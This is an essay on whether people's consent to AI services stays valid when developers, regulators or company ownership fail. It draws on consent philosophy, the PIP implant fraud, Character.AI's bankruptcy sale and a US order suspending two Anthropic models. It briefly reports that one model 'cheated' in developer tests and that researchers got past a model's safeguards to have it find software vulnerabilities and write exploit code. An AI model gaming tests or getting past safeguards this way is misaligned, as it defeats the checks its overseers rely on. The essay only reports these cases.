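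Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, works out a duty-first principle in more detail. In one example, officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut across the site gets hurt. His choice excuses the officials only if they took reasonable care and warned people. Dougherty generalizes this into the Facilitative Duty Principle. Under this principle, someone who has a duty to help you make a decision can't use that decision to justify interfering with your body or property if their failure to help explains what you decided.

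He applies the principle to two researchers who give patients radium enemas. The first, in 1900, doesn't know that radioactivity is dangerous. He discloses every risk he knows of, so he breaches no duty. The second, in 2000, knows about the danger and doesn't disclose it, so his patient's consent is invalid.

A developer's ignorance can be less innocent than it was in 1900, because a company can stay ignorant of a fault by not testing for it. Dougherty limits the duty of disclosure to what the receiver of consent can reasonably be expected to know. A company that treats adults of every skin color can reasonably be expected to know how its software performs on dark skin.

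The breach must also have affected the patient's choice. If Nolla concealed a fault but knowing about it would not have changed her mind, she cannot use the principle to call her consent invalid. She could still complain that Nolla was negligent, because it took the risk that the fault would matter to her.

Dougherty thinks that consent can also fail when nobody has breached a duty. He imagines a medic who can free a refugee from a damaged shelter by moving him, at a 50% risk of paralysis. There are other options, but the two share no language, so the medic can't explain them or the risk. The refugee gives a thumbs-up to being moved. The medic has done everything possible, but the refugee still knows too little to consent, so the medic must act in the refugee's best interests. Dougherty's principle, as he words it, applies only when whoever receives the consent knows how badly placed the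 other person is to give it, so it covers the medic but not a company unaware of a fault in its software.

In earlier work, Dougherty held a stricter view, on which any "deal-breaker" the consenter doesn't know about invalidates consent. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) discuss a case he raised against himself. Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that Stalin once owned them, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepted that her consent was invalid, but thought that Candace's justifiable ignorance fully excused her. Bromwich and Millum reply that anyone who has reason to think a deal-breaker likely must check for it, so on Dougherty's view people who hardly know each other would have to spend an hour going through possible deal-breakers before having sex.

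An AI company would be in a worse position, because with thousands of customers it could be almost certain that some would object to something about its system. Bromwich and Millum also report a referee's point that other unknown facts might outweigh the deal-breaker. A patient who would refuse if she learned that the software sometimes mistakes another rash for acne might agree after all if she also learned that her local doctors make the same mistake more often.

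People can also consent to a risk without consenting to the bad outcome. Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, cite Hallie Liberto's example of a woman who has sex knowing that there is a small chance of pregnancy. Her consent was valid, even though she would have refused if she had known that she would become pregnant. An acne patient who knows that the software sometimes errs likewise can't call her consent invalid just because it erred with her. But if the consent screen led her to expect errors in 4% of cases, and the true figure for skin like hers is 30%, she agreed to a much smaller risk than the one she faced.

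### Whether her permission covers this system

That suggests asking what the patient agreed to, instead of whether something invalidated her agreement. In another of Dougherty's examples, he loathes chihuahuas but lets a friend keep her chihuahua at his house because she says that it is a Great Dane. He concluded that the lie invalidated his consent. Tilton and Ichikawa think that his consent was valid but covered only a Great Dane, so he never gave her permission to bring a chihuahua.

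They argue for this by imagining a liar who has a change of heart. If the friend brought a Great Dane after all, she would be doing what he had agreed to, so his agreement must have permitted something. In the same way, if Nolla lied about having the state's approval and then obtained it before treating the patient, the patient would get the service she had agreed to.

People rarely spell out everything they are agreeing to. Tilton and Ichikawa think convention determines the rest, so anyone with unusual wishes has to state them. For example, if you let visitors in to inspect the windows, you haven't agreed to let them come back in the middle of the night.

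By convention, a patient who agrees to a prescription presumably agrees to one that the law allows, so her consent would not cover software running on a forged permit. It is less clear whether her consent covers only software that an official has examined. Prescribing software is too new for a settled convention, and Tilton and Ichikawa accept that some conventions are indeterminate. Utah's office says that accepting a company does not mean endorsing it, but few patients will have read that. If a company prints "state-reviewed" beside the button, it has little ground to object when patients take the review as part of what they are agreeing to.

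A patient could also make approval an explicit condition. Chadha's *Conditional Consent* (2021) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The patient can limit what she permits, or she can make whether she consents at all depend on the condition. In his example of the second, Aliyah tells Beau that if he visits his mother on Wednesday, she consents to his entering her apartment on Friday. If he doesn't visit, she hasn't consented to anything.

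If the approval turned out to be forged, the effect would depend on which permissions the patient had made conditional on it. Suppose she had permitted Nolla to store her photographs, but had permitted treatment only by approved software. The treatment would be unauthorized, but Nolla could keep the photographs. If the patient had made all her consent conditional on approval, Nolla would have no right to the photographs either.

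Someone can breach such a condition without lying or deserving blame. In another of Chadha's examples, a woman consents to sex on condition that the man wears a condom, and it comes off without his noticing. He no longer has her consent, though the law need not punish him. A clinic that unknowingly used unapproved software could be in a similar position.

A patient who clicks "agree" cannot add conditions, but the company could write on the consent screen that the patient consents only if the state has examined the current version of the software. This would give the company a strong reason to make sure the state had done so.

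The theories so far mostly allow someone to give an untrustworthy company valid consent if it is truthful about the treatment and does what she agreed to. In *Caring for Valid Sexual Consent*, Israel (2024) argues that consent of any kind is valid only if the person giving it justifiably trusts the receiver to stay within its terms. Following Hawley, Israel requires competence and commitment from the receiver, but not good motives. A patient can trust an unfamiliar physician not to perform some other procedure because the physician could face a lawsuit or lose hospital privileges. Without such grounds for trust, consent is invalid on this view even if nothing goes wrong, just as a lucky guess is not knowledge.

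Overseers can help make consent valid, because their threat of punishment gives patients grounds for trust. Yet a patient who relies on a skillfully forged approval seems to satisfy Israel's condition. A patient who taps to consent because she likes the logo does not, even if the company is scrupulous. It is hard to accept that this second patient's consent is invalid when she is agreeing only to a mild cream, since the company would wrong her by doing exactly what she asked and could not know it. That conclusion is more plausible when she understands very little of what she is permitting and has to rely on trust for the rest.

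### When the fault lies with someone else

The most detailed theories of third-party fault concern coercion, so they apply to a failed regulator only by analogy. Kiener starts with a case where someone threatens to beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo. The tattooist knows about the threat and can't stop it, so he gives her the tattoo she asks for. Kiener thinks the tattooist does not wrong her, and that her consent must therefore be valid.

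He concludes that consent is invalid if the receiver obtained it by coercion, but not if coercion merely motivated it. A receiver obtains consent by coercion if he takes part in the threat, exploits it, or denies the victim a way out that he could have offered without undue burden. For example, if the tattooist charged the desperate woman five times the usual price, her consent to the price would be invalid, but her consent to the tattoo would not.

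By analogy, a regulator's failure would not by itself invalidate the patient's consent to treatment by Nolla. But her consent would be invalid if Nolla had caused the failure, could easily have corrected it, or knew the approval was worthless and used it to win customers.

The philosopher David Owens, whom Kiener quotes, asks less of the receiver. He holds that misrepresentation and coercion can invalidate a promise only if the person receiving it caused them or knew of them beforehand, and he thinks the same is true of consent. Kiener objects with the case of a surgeon who didn't know that a woman was donating a kidney only because her uncle had threatened her. The surgeon could have helped her by declaring her an incompatible donor. Her consent was invalid because he should have noticed the threat. Kiener's standard suits AI better, because under Owens's a clinic would benefit from never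 asking how its supplier had tested a model.

*Consenting Under Coercion* (Bajaj and Tomlin, 2023) argues that a person's consent can be partially valid when a third party severely coerces her into giving it. On this view, her consent weakens the recipient's duty to her but doesn't remove it, so he may go ahead only if he has another strong reason, such as saving her life. Even then, he wrongs her and should regret it. The paper compares him to Alan, who promises a traveling friend that he won't worry her parents, then tells them she is in serious danger so that they can help her. Alan acts rightly and for her benefit, but he still breaches a duty to her.

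If mistakes can also make consent partially valid, a doctor might still be right to use an AI system after discovering that its approval is worthless, when the patient agreed to the system, can no longer be consulted and will die without it. Treating acne is rarely that urgent, so Nolla would have to tell the patient and ask for consent again.

Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, gives a different test. A bully threatens to smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, so she asks the bystander to smash the teapot. She wants him to do this, given a threat that neither of them can remove. She therefore authorizes him to act on her behalf, and her consent is valid. In another case, the bully will spare her glasses as soon as she asks a stranger to pinch her, even if the stranger doesn't do it. She doesn't want the stranger to pinch her, so her request is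 insincere and he may not do it.

The analogy with a failed regulator is weakest on what the person consenting knows. The woman with the teapot knows about the threat, so her request shows what she wants in spite of it. Dougherty explicitly assumes that the person consenting has accurate beliefs about what will happen if she refuses. A patient who doesn't know that the state never examined the software can't tell Nolla what she would want if she did know. The patient is freer than the woman with the teapot because she can refuse without penalty, but her choice is a poorer guide to what she wants. An innocent company may therefore have a weaker claim to rely on her consent than these theories of coercion suggest.

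Under section 164 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential 1981 summary of American contract law, a person can generally cancel a contract if a third party's fraudulent or material misrepresentation induced her to make it and she was justified in relying on it. But she can't cancel if the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the misrepresentation, and has already given something of value or materially relied on the deal. If an outside auditor had lied about the app and Nolla had no reason to suspect it, a patient who had received her treatment plan would probably still owe the month's $4.99.

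Her consent to the treatment may still have been invalid. The contract rule settles which of two innocent parties should bear a loss, and a company doesn't acquire a right to treat someone's face by spending money on the preparations. A companion work, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, is more relevant because it covers consent to what would otherwise be an injury. It also gives innocent receivers of consent considerable protection. A substantial mistake about the nature of the act or the expected harm makes consent ineffective only if the receiver knew of the mistake or caused it by misrepresentation.

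### Four cases from the Utah pilot

The table gives the likely verdicts on the acne patient's consent in four invented cases. In each case, she would have refused if she had known the truth.

| What had already gone wrong | Duty-first theories | Awareness-first theories | Content theories | Does Nolla wrong her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software had a defect that nobody knew of, despite careful testing | Valid | Valid, unless any unknown deal-breaker counts | Her consent usually covers it, since she permitted fallible software | No |
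| Nolla had hidden a serious defect from the regulator and from her | Invalid | Invalid | Her consent doesn't cover it if the risk is far greater than she accepted | Yes |
| The regulator had approved the software without examining it, though the software is sound | Valid, unless Nolla knew or should have known | Invalid only if she had to know whether anyone had checked | Unclear, because convention is unsettled | Probably not |
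| Nolla had forged the approval | Invalid | Invalid if she had to know whether the state had approved it | Her consent doesn't cover it | Yes |

A defect that nobody knew about can scar a patient without anyone having wronged her. Nolla may still have to compensate her, because the law can make a company pay for harm even when the injured person's consent was valid.

If the software has a hidden defect, whether the patient's consent is valid depends largely on what Nolla told her. If Nolla deceived the state but described the defect plainly on the consent screen, she could validly accept the risk. Dougherty holds that people can take responsibility for their own ignorance, so her consent would also be valid if she chose not to read a reasonably short screen. If a clinic had bought the software from a developer that hid the defect from everybody, the clinic would have breached no duty. In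 that case, the most defensible verdict is that the clinic blamelessly treats her in a way she did not permit, and the developer wrongs her through the clinic.

Suppose a patient gets the sound treatment she hoped for from software the regulator never examined. She was lucky, because the regulator would not have caught any fault. If the state had led her to expect an examination, she has a complaint against the state. She has a complaint against Nolla only if Nolla knew or should have known that her reason for trusting the software was false, or if she agreed only to the use of software that somebody had examined.

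A forged approval is the clearest case of a wrong without harm. Even if the cream clears the patient's skin, Nolla treated her without her permission. Someone who enters a house by posing as a meter reader is likewise trespassing, even if he takes nothing.

Theories disagree about whether a patient's consent is valid if she learns of the forgery and doesn't mind. Tilton and Ichikawa argue that a man who secretly removes a condom violates his partner's consent even if she doesn't mind afterwards and would have agreed if asked, because she did not agree. By the same reasoning, if a patient agreed to an approved service, Nolla wrongs her even if she would have signed up for an unapproved one. Under Dougherty's Facilitative Duty Principle, her consent would stand because the forgery was not why she gave it, although Nolla would still have lied to her. Tilton and Ichikawa's answer fits better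 if she made approval a condition, and Dougherty's if she barely noticed the state's seal.

Even if a dishonest consultant had deceived Nolla by selling it the forged approval, Nolla could have checked the approval by calling the office that supposedly issued it. By Kiener's standard, a company that didn't call should have known the approval was forged, and it cannot rely on the patient's consent. A company has less excuse for missing a forgery than for missing an unknown software defect, which is much harder to find.

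### What most people think about consent and fraud

Many patients might disagree that the forgery made their consent invalid. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers gave American survey respondents more than two dozen scenarios involving surgery, medical research, contracts, police searches and sex. Large majorities thought that people who were tricked into agreeing had still given valid consent, even when they would have refused if they had known the truth. These people included patients whose doctors had lied to them about surgery. But respondents largely agreed that coercion and incapacity invalidate consent.

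Courts usually hold that fraud invalidates consent, except in cases about sex. In 1888, for example, a New York court held that a young woman had not consented to board a ship for Panama, because the man who persuaded her had promised her work as a governess but meant to put her in a brothel.

Sommers reports further experiments indicating that respondents really believed the deceived person had given up a right, and weren't just using the word "consent" loosely. Their judgments roughly matched an old legal distinction between lies about the nature of an act and lies about something tangential to it. If this pattern extends to AI, people would probably say that a patient had not consented if she thought she was sending her photographs to a human doctor, but they might well say she had if the lie was only about the state's approval.

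Sommers acknowledges that surveys can't show that the respondents are right. One reason to doubt them is that a deceived patient can be as unable as a coerced one to get the treatment she wants on terms she would accept. But their view could still affect what happens after a fraud, since Sommers suggests that victims may fail to complain because they wrongly think they have waived their rights. A patient who learns that Nolla forged its approval may decide that she has no grounds for complaint because she tapped "agree". Regulators would then hear of fewer frauds than occur.

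### The PIP breast implants

Hundreds of thousands of women consented to breast implant surgery after the manufacturer had deceived its certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared, and hid this when the German certifier TÜV Rheinland visited. TÜV Rheinland had been assessing PIP's quality system since 1997, and the implants carried the CE mark required for sale in the European Union. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then an estimated 300,000 or more women had received them. In 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

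The women had given their consent to surgeons, most of whom presumably knew nothing of the fraud. A duty-first theorist would say that the consent was valid and the surgeons did not wrong them. Tilton and Ichikawa's approach fits the case better. The women had agreed to implants filled with medical silicone and got something else. A woman whose implants never leaked still had a substance in her body that she hadn't agreed to, and it would be odd to tell her she had consented to it because her surgeon was honest. PIP wronged her, even though the surgeon was blameless and her health may not have suffered. An AI company could commit a similar fraud by submitting one model for certification and running a cheaper one for patients.

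Courts took years to decide whether the certifier was also at fault. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that its inspectors would have discovered the fraud if they had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In June 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim.

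French courts reached a different result. A court in Toulon held the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

Under the European ruling, a certifier that saw no warning signs could meet its legal duties without ever testing the gel. Few of the women can have understood the CE mark that way. Since 2021, EU rules have required certifiers of such implants to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years.

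## What happens to consent if one of them fails afterwards

PIP deceived its certifier before surgeons put the implants in. In other cases, nothing is wrong when a person consents, and the failure comes later. Suppose an acne patient signs up in October, when the software works well, Nolla is honest and the state is monitoring both. By March, Nolla has replaced the software, sold itself to another company or lost the state's permission, and the patient hasn't looked at the consent screen since October.

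### Lapse, withdrawal and a duty to ask again

Her permission might have lapsed, meaning it ended without her doing anything. It might stand until she withdraws it. Or it might stand for now, while Nolla has a duty to tell her what has changed and ask her again. The difference matters most if nobody says anything. If it has lapsed, Nolla wrongs her the next time it scans her face. If it stands until she withdraws it, Nolla can carry on for years. If Nolla has a duty to tell her, it can carry on for as long as it reasonably takes to reach her, but wrongs her if it continues after that.

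A house-sitter's permission can expire, be withdrawn or need to be confirmed again. If you lend her your house until Sunday, she has no right to be there on Monday. If you regret the arrangement on Thursday, she may stay until you tell her to go. If the front-door lock breaks on Friday, she needn't leave at once, but she should call you, because you agreed to let her look after a house that locked.

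If a company's agent still has a customer's password and she has never complained, that is only weak evidence that she still consents. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) distinguishes control over a decision from authorization for it. If a person can't withdraw a delegation without undue burden, the control may continue after the authorization has ended. Some customers who haven't canceled are content, but others have forgotten that they signed up or would cancel if they knew what had changed.

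Farzulla also holds that a decision can become unauthorized after material changes to the stakes, the participants, the information or the available options. If consent lapsed automatically after every such change, too many permissions would end. When a better acne app comes out, the patient's options change, but Nolla doesn't wrong her by scanning her face that morning. Automatic lapse can also be dangerous, for example if a diabetic's insulin software switched itself off whenever somebody published a worrying study.

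A person's consent lapses if the company would now be doing something she never agreed to, or if a condition she set no longer holds. If the company is doing the same thing as before but her grounds for trusting it have weakened, it should tell her and let her decide whether to continue. Otherwise, her consent stands until she withdraws it, even if she has privately changed her mind.

Israel's view that consent requires justified trust seems to imply that consent would end as soon as the grounds for trust did, even if neither party had noticed. A clinic would then start wronging its patients at a moment it couldn't identify. This is stricter than a duty to tell patients about the change, which is fairer because it begins when the clinic knows about the change or should know.

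### The research rule on new findings

American rules for research on people contain a well-developed version of this duty. Where appropriate, researchers must tell volunteers at the start that they will pass on significant new findings that may affect the volunteers' willingness to continue (45 CFR 46.116(c)(5)). The same regulation requires researchers to tell volunteers that they can leave at any time without penalty and, where appropriate, to explain the consequences of leaving and how to do so in an orderly way.

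The Women's Health Initiative is a good example of such notice. One of its trials gave 16,608 American women either a combination of hormones or a placebo. In 2000 and 2001, on the advice of an independent board that monitored the data, the researchers told participants about a small increase in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among women taking hormones. The board didn't think the increase was large enough to stop the trial, so each woman could decide whether to go on. In July 2002, after the evidence of breast cancer risk had crossed a limit fixed in advance, the researchers ended the trial early and told the women to stop taking the pills.

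AI companies could copy two things from this. The women heard about the findings well before anyone had shown that the hormones did more harm than good, because they might have wanted to leave. People outside the research team also reviewed the data and advised when to tell the women. An AI company has an obvious motive to classify few findings as significant if it makes that decision alone.

The regulation requires only a statement that researchers will share new findings, and mostly leaves ethics boards to decide whether volunteers must sign a new form. This suits trials, because their staff see the volunteers regularly. But a person who used 20 AI services, each updated monthly, would receive 240 notices a year if every update counted as significant, and would probably soon stop reading them.

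### When an update changes the system

Most updates therefore shouldn't require new consent. If Nolla's new version chooses from the same creams and makes slightly fewer mistakes, the patient's permission covers it. If the new version can also prescribe antibiotic pills, her permission doesn't cover them, because she agreed to something for her skin.

An update can be harder to judge when it improves the average but raises the risk for some patients. Suppose the overall error rate falls from 4% to 3%, but the rate for the tenth of patients with very dark skin rises from 5% to 12%. The rate for everyone else falls from about 3.9% to 2%. Only the patients with very dark skin need notice of this, since they now face more than twice the risk they accepted.

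The FDA has a similar problem with AI medical devices. A company normally needs new authorization from the agency before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks.

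For example, a company that makes a skin scanner might plan to retrain it on pictures from new phone cameras, and to release the new version only if it still detects at least 90% of the cases in a test set. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the company wants the scanner to look for melanoma instead of acne, the plan doesn't cover the change.

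Patients could consent in the same way. The acne patient might agree to any future version that chooses from the same list of creams and has passed a stated test on skin like hers. She would know the next version's limits without knowing its details, much as biobank donors know what kind of research they are supporting. The FDA's approval of a plan can't give this consent for her, since she may never have heard of the plan. The approval determines which changes the company must bring back to the agency.

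Such plans also need a fixed point of comparison. If each version may be one percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower a system's accuracy from 96% to 86% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the patient first agreed to would prevent this.

Change plans are less useful for general-purpose models, because developers learn much of what has changed only by testing the new version. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated less than Fable 5.1 in peralice's tests, but those tests predicted its behavior elsewhere less well than they had predicted Fable 5.1's. Someone who had let Fable 5.1 manage her mail because of such tests would want to know about both changes.

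### When the company changes hands

After a sale, the software may be unchanged, but a company the patient never chose now holds her permission. Users of Character.AI now face this situation. Its chatbots play characters, including "therapists" and "physicians", and some users have told them about self-harm and eating disorders. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and sought to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

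The company had told users that it would not sell their personal information, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). But *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued in court that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. Both statements could be accurate, since many privacy policies promise not to sell data but elsewhere allow the company to transfer it in a merger or bankruptcy.

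The wording matters because US bankruptcy law partly protects such promises. If a company's policy forbids giving personal data to outsiders, the company can sell the data only as the policy allows, or with the court's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has examined the sale. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases asked for an ombudsman, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. On October 30 the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require one.

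*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft sale contract left out all nine of the states' conditions. The signed contract of November 16 included Character.AI's promises about privacy consents and age checks, but they would expire when the sale closed. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the signed contract also called for a court order moving the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Those third parties would include the people who wrote the chats.

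The buyer in that contract, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI picked it as an opening bidder, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The judge made the company reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it. No user could have had grounds to trust a company that new.

On November 23, the attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., challenged the plan. They said the sale covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete a user's data when she asked, and could pass it on without telling her. They also objected that bidders had learned more than the court about the company's safety failures.

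Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will get the brand, the apps, the AI models and users' information, so that people can keep using their accounts and reading their old chats. Accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. Disney will separately pay $20 million for other assets, including a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The court has not yet approved either deal. It has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and Character.ai expects to close at the end of the month.

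Excluding minors answers one of the strongest objections, but it can protect only those the company knows are minors. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date when she signed up might be treated as an adult in the sale.

Character.AI has a reasonable argument for moving the adults' chats too. Many users would be upset to find in January that years of conversations were gone, and the permission to store them arguably lasts for a short time after the sale if the buyer does nothing else with them. Permission to study the chats for advertising, or to train a different product on them, does not pass to the buyer just because the old company had it. Users had chosen whom to confide in, so the buyer should tell them about the sale and ask permission even to store the chats.

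Many users won't answer, and somebody has to decide how to count them. If 30% agreed, 10% refused and 60% never replied, the company could report either 30% or 90% consent. Farzulla recommends reporting both figures and keeping the absence of an objection separate from a recorded yes. The buyer could lock silent users' chats so that nobody could read them until each user logged in and chose. This would probably lower the price and leave less for Character.AI's creditors. But even if the whole winning bid paid for user accounts, and nothing for the brand, the apps or the models, it would come to less than $2 for each adult American account.

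### When a government withdraws its backing

Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June 2026 because of a government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived by letter on June 12, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

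The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, so a customer might have trusted the model more. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around those safeguards and got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

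Customers' permissions didn't lapse in the meantime. A woman who had let Fable sort her mail, for example, had not withdrawn her permission. The order stopped Anthropic from acting on that permission, but it had nothing to do with what the company owed her.

It is less clear whether the order gave her a reason to reconsider. If Anthropic's account is right, the government feared that attackers would misuse Fable, which is little evidence of how well it handles an ordinary person's mail. If officials had instead found that Fable forwarded private messages to strangers, Anthropic would have had to tell her and ask for her consent again before switching it back on. But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, so customers had only Anthropic's account to rely on.

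Four members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department on June 18 asking for its evidence, its criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A senior Commerce official later said the decision had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). A regulator may have to act before it can fully explain why. But people who relied on its judgment can't do much with an unexplained withdrawal, because they don't know whether to worry about their own data or somebody else's network.

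Fable also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. A programmer at her desk can read the notice and object, but if she has left an agent working overnight, she may find out only in the morning that a different model has already changed her code.

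### When it is too late to withdraw

Withdrawing consent affects only what hasn't happened yet. The acne patient can stop using a cream, but nobody can take back a secret that a buyer's staff have read. Even federal guidance allows researchers to keep and analyze the data they collected before a volunteer left.

Stopping an action partway can be worse than finishing it. If a patient under local anesthetic changes her mind during an operation, the surgeon still has to close the wound. If an AI agent deletes a clinic's old appointment list and loses access before writing the new one, the clinic has neither. Before such a task starts, the permission for it should cover how to stop.

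Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a request for approval after a payment or a message has gone out "records consent too late". They examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, for evidence of controls. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints in six and ways to recover from a mistake in two. Developers may have controls that they don't describe in public. But the researchers chose unusually detailed documents, and even from these a customer would rarely find out beforehand whether she could undo an agent's mistake.

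DeBardeleben argues that claims of trust must scale with what a system can change and how hard the change is to undo. Reversibility raises the earlier risk threshold, B/(B + H). If withdrawing consent would prevent or repair a share r of the harm H, the threshold becomes B/(B + (1 − r) × H). With the harm again at 99 times the benefit, a person who can avoid 90% of it by withdrawing can accept a risk of about 9% instead of 1%.

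That assumes she hears about the failure in time. If she hears in time only half the time, withdrawal prevents 45% of the harm on average, and the limit drops to about 1.8%. Slow notice can therefore remove most of the protection that a right to withdraw seems to give. Australia's government learned in September of a breach in June, so it could not have limited anything that happened in July.

Someone who hands over information she can't get back also needs grounds for trusting whoever may hold it later. If a chatbot company has a 5% chance each year of being sold or going bankrupt, the chance over ten years is about 40%. At that risk, a user might reasonably tell the chatbot about her favorite films, but not about her suicidal thoughts unless she can delete the chats or the company can't read them. The trust required depends on how much permanent harm an action could do, not on whether the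 action can be undone. An assistant doesn't need a long track record before it sends a thank-you note, for example, even though the note can't be unsent.

### Who owes notice, a halt or compensation

When the basis for a person's consent changes, the company relying on that consent should normally tell her, because it knows who she is and is still acting on her consent. Other parties often have to supply the information or stop the system.

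| What changes | Her earlier permission | Who must tell her | Who must stop | Who owes compensation for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update does something she never agreed to | Lapses for the new action | The company serving her, once the developer has told it | The company serving her, and the developer if only it can restore the old version | The company serving her, which can then claim from the developer |
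| The company is sold | Covers storage while the buyer asks again, but not new uses | The seller before the sale, the buyer afterwards | The buyer, until she agrees to any new use | The seller for earlier harm, the buyer for its own conduct |
| A regulator withdraws over a danger to users | Stands, but the company must ask again before resuming | The regulator publicly, the company directly | The company, as soon as it can do so safely | The company, if it caused the danger or ignored it |
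| A regulator withdraws for an unrelated reason | Stands | The company | The company, as far as the order requires | Usually nobody, though she should get a refund for service she paid for and didn't receive |

A duty to give notice needs a deadline. European data-protection law generally gives a company 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to report it to the authorities, and requires it to tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. Something similar could apply when a developer discovers that an update has made its model less safe. The developer would have a few days to tell the companies that use the model, so that a clinic, for example, could warn its patients.

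A company might also refuse to stop its agent, or be unable to. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that people should have a protected right to let AI agents operate their online accounts, but only if they can revoke an agent's access. An agent that ignored a revocation would lose that protection, and the bank or mail provider could shut it out. This would give the user a second way to stop the agent, without relying on its maker, but she would have to reach the bank before the agent spent her money.

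Compensation is the hardest remedy to get when the developer fails. The November 16 contract called for the court to find that Character.AI's buyer bears no liability for users' interactions before the sale. If the court agrees, a user harmed by an earlier conversation can claim only from what is left of the old company, alongside its other creditors. A user harmed next year by something the buyer does with her old chats should be in a better position, because that would be the buyer's own act.

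If Nolla went bankrupt, the self-insurance that Utah accepts in place of a malpractice policy would be worth very little to a patient. Even with a malpractice policy, a patient whose scar appeared after Nolla had closed might get nothing, because many policies pay only for claims made while they are in force. To cover later claims, the company might have needed to buy extended cover while it still had the money.
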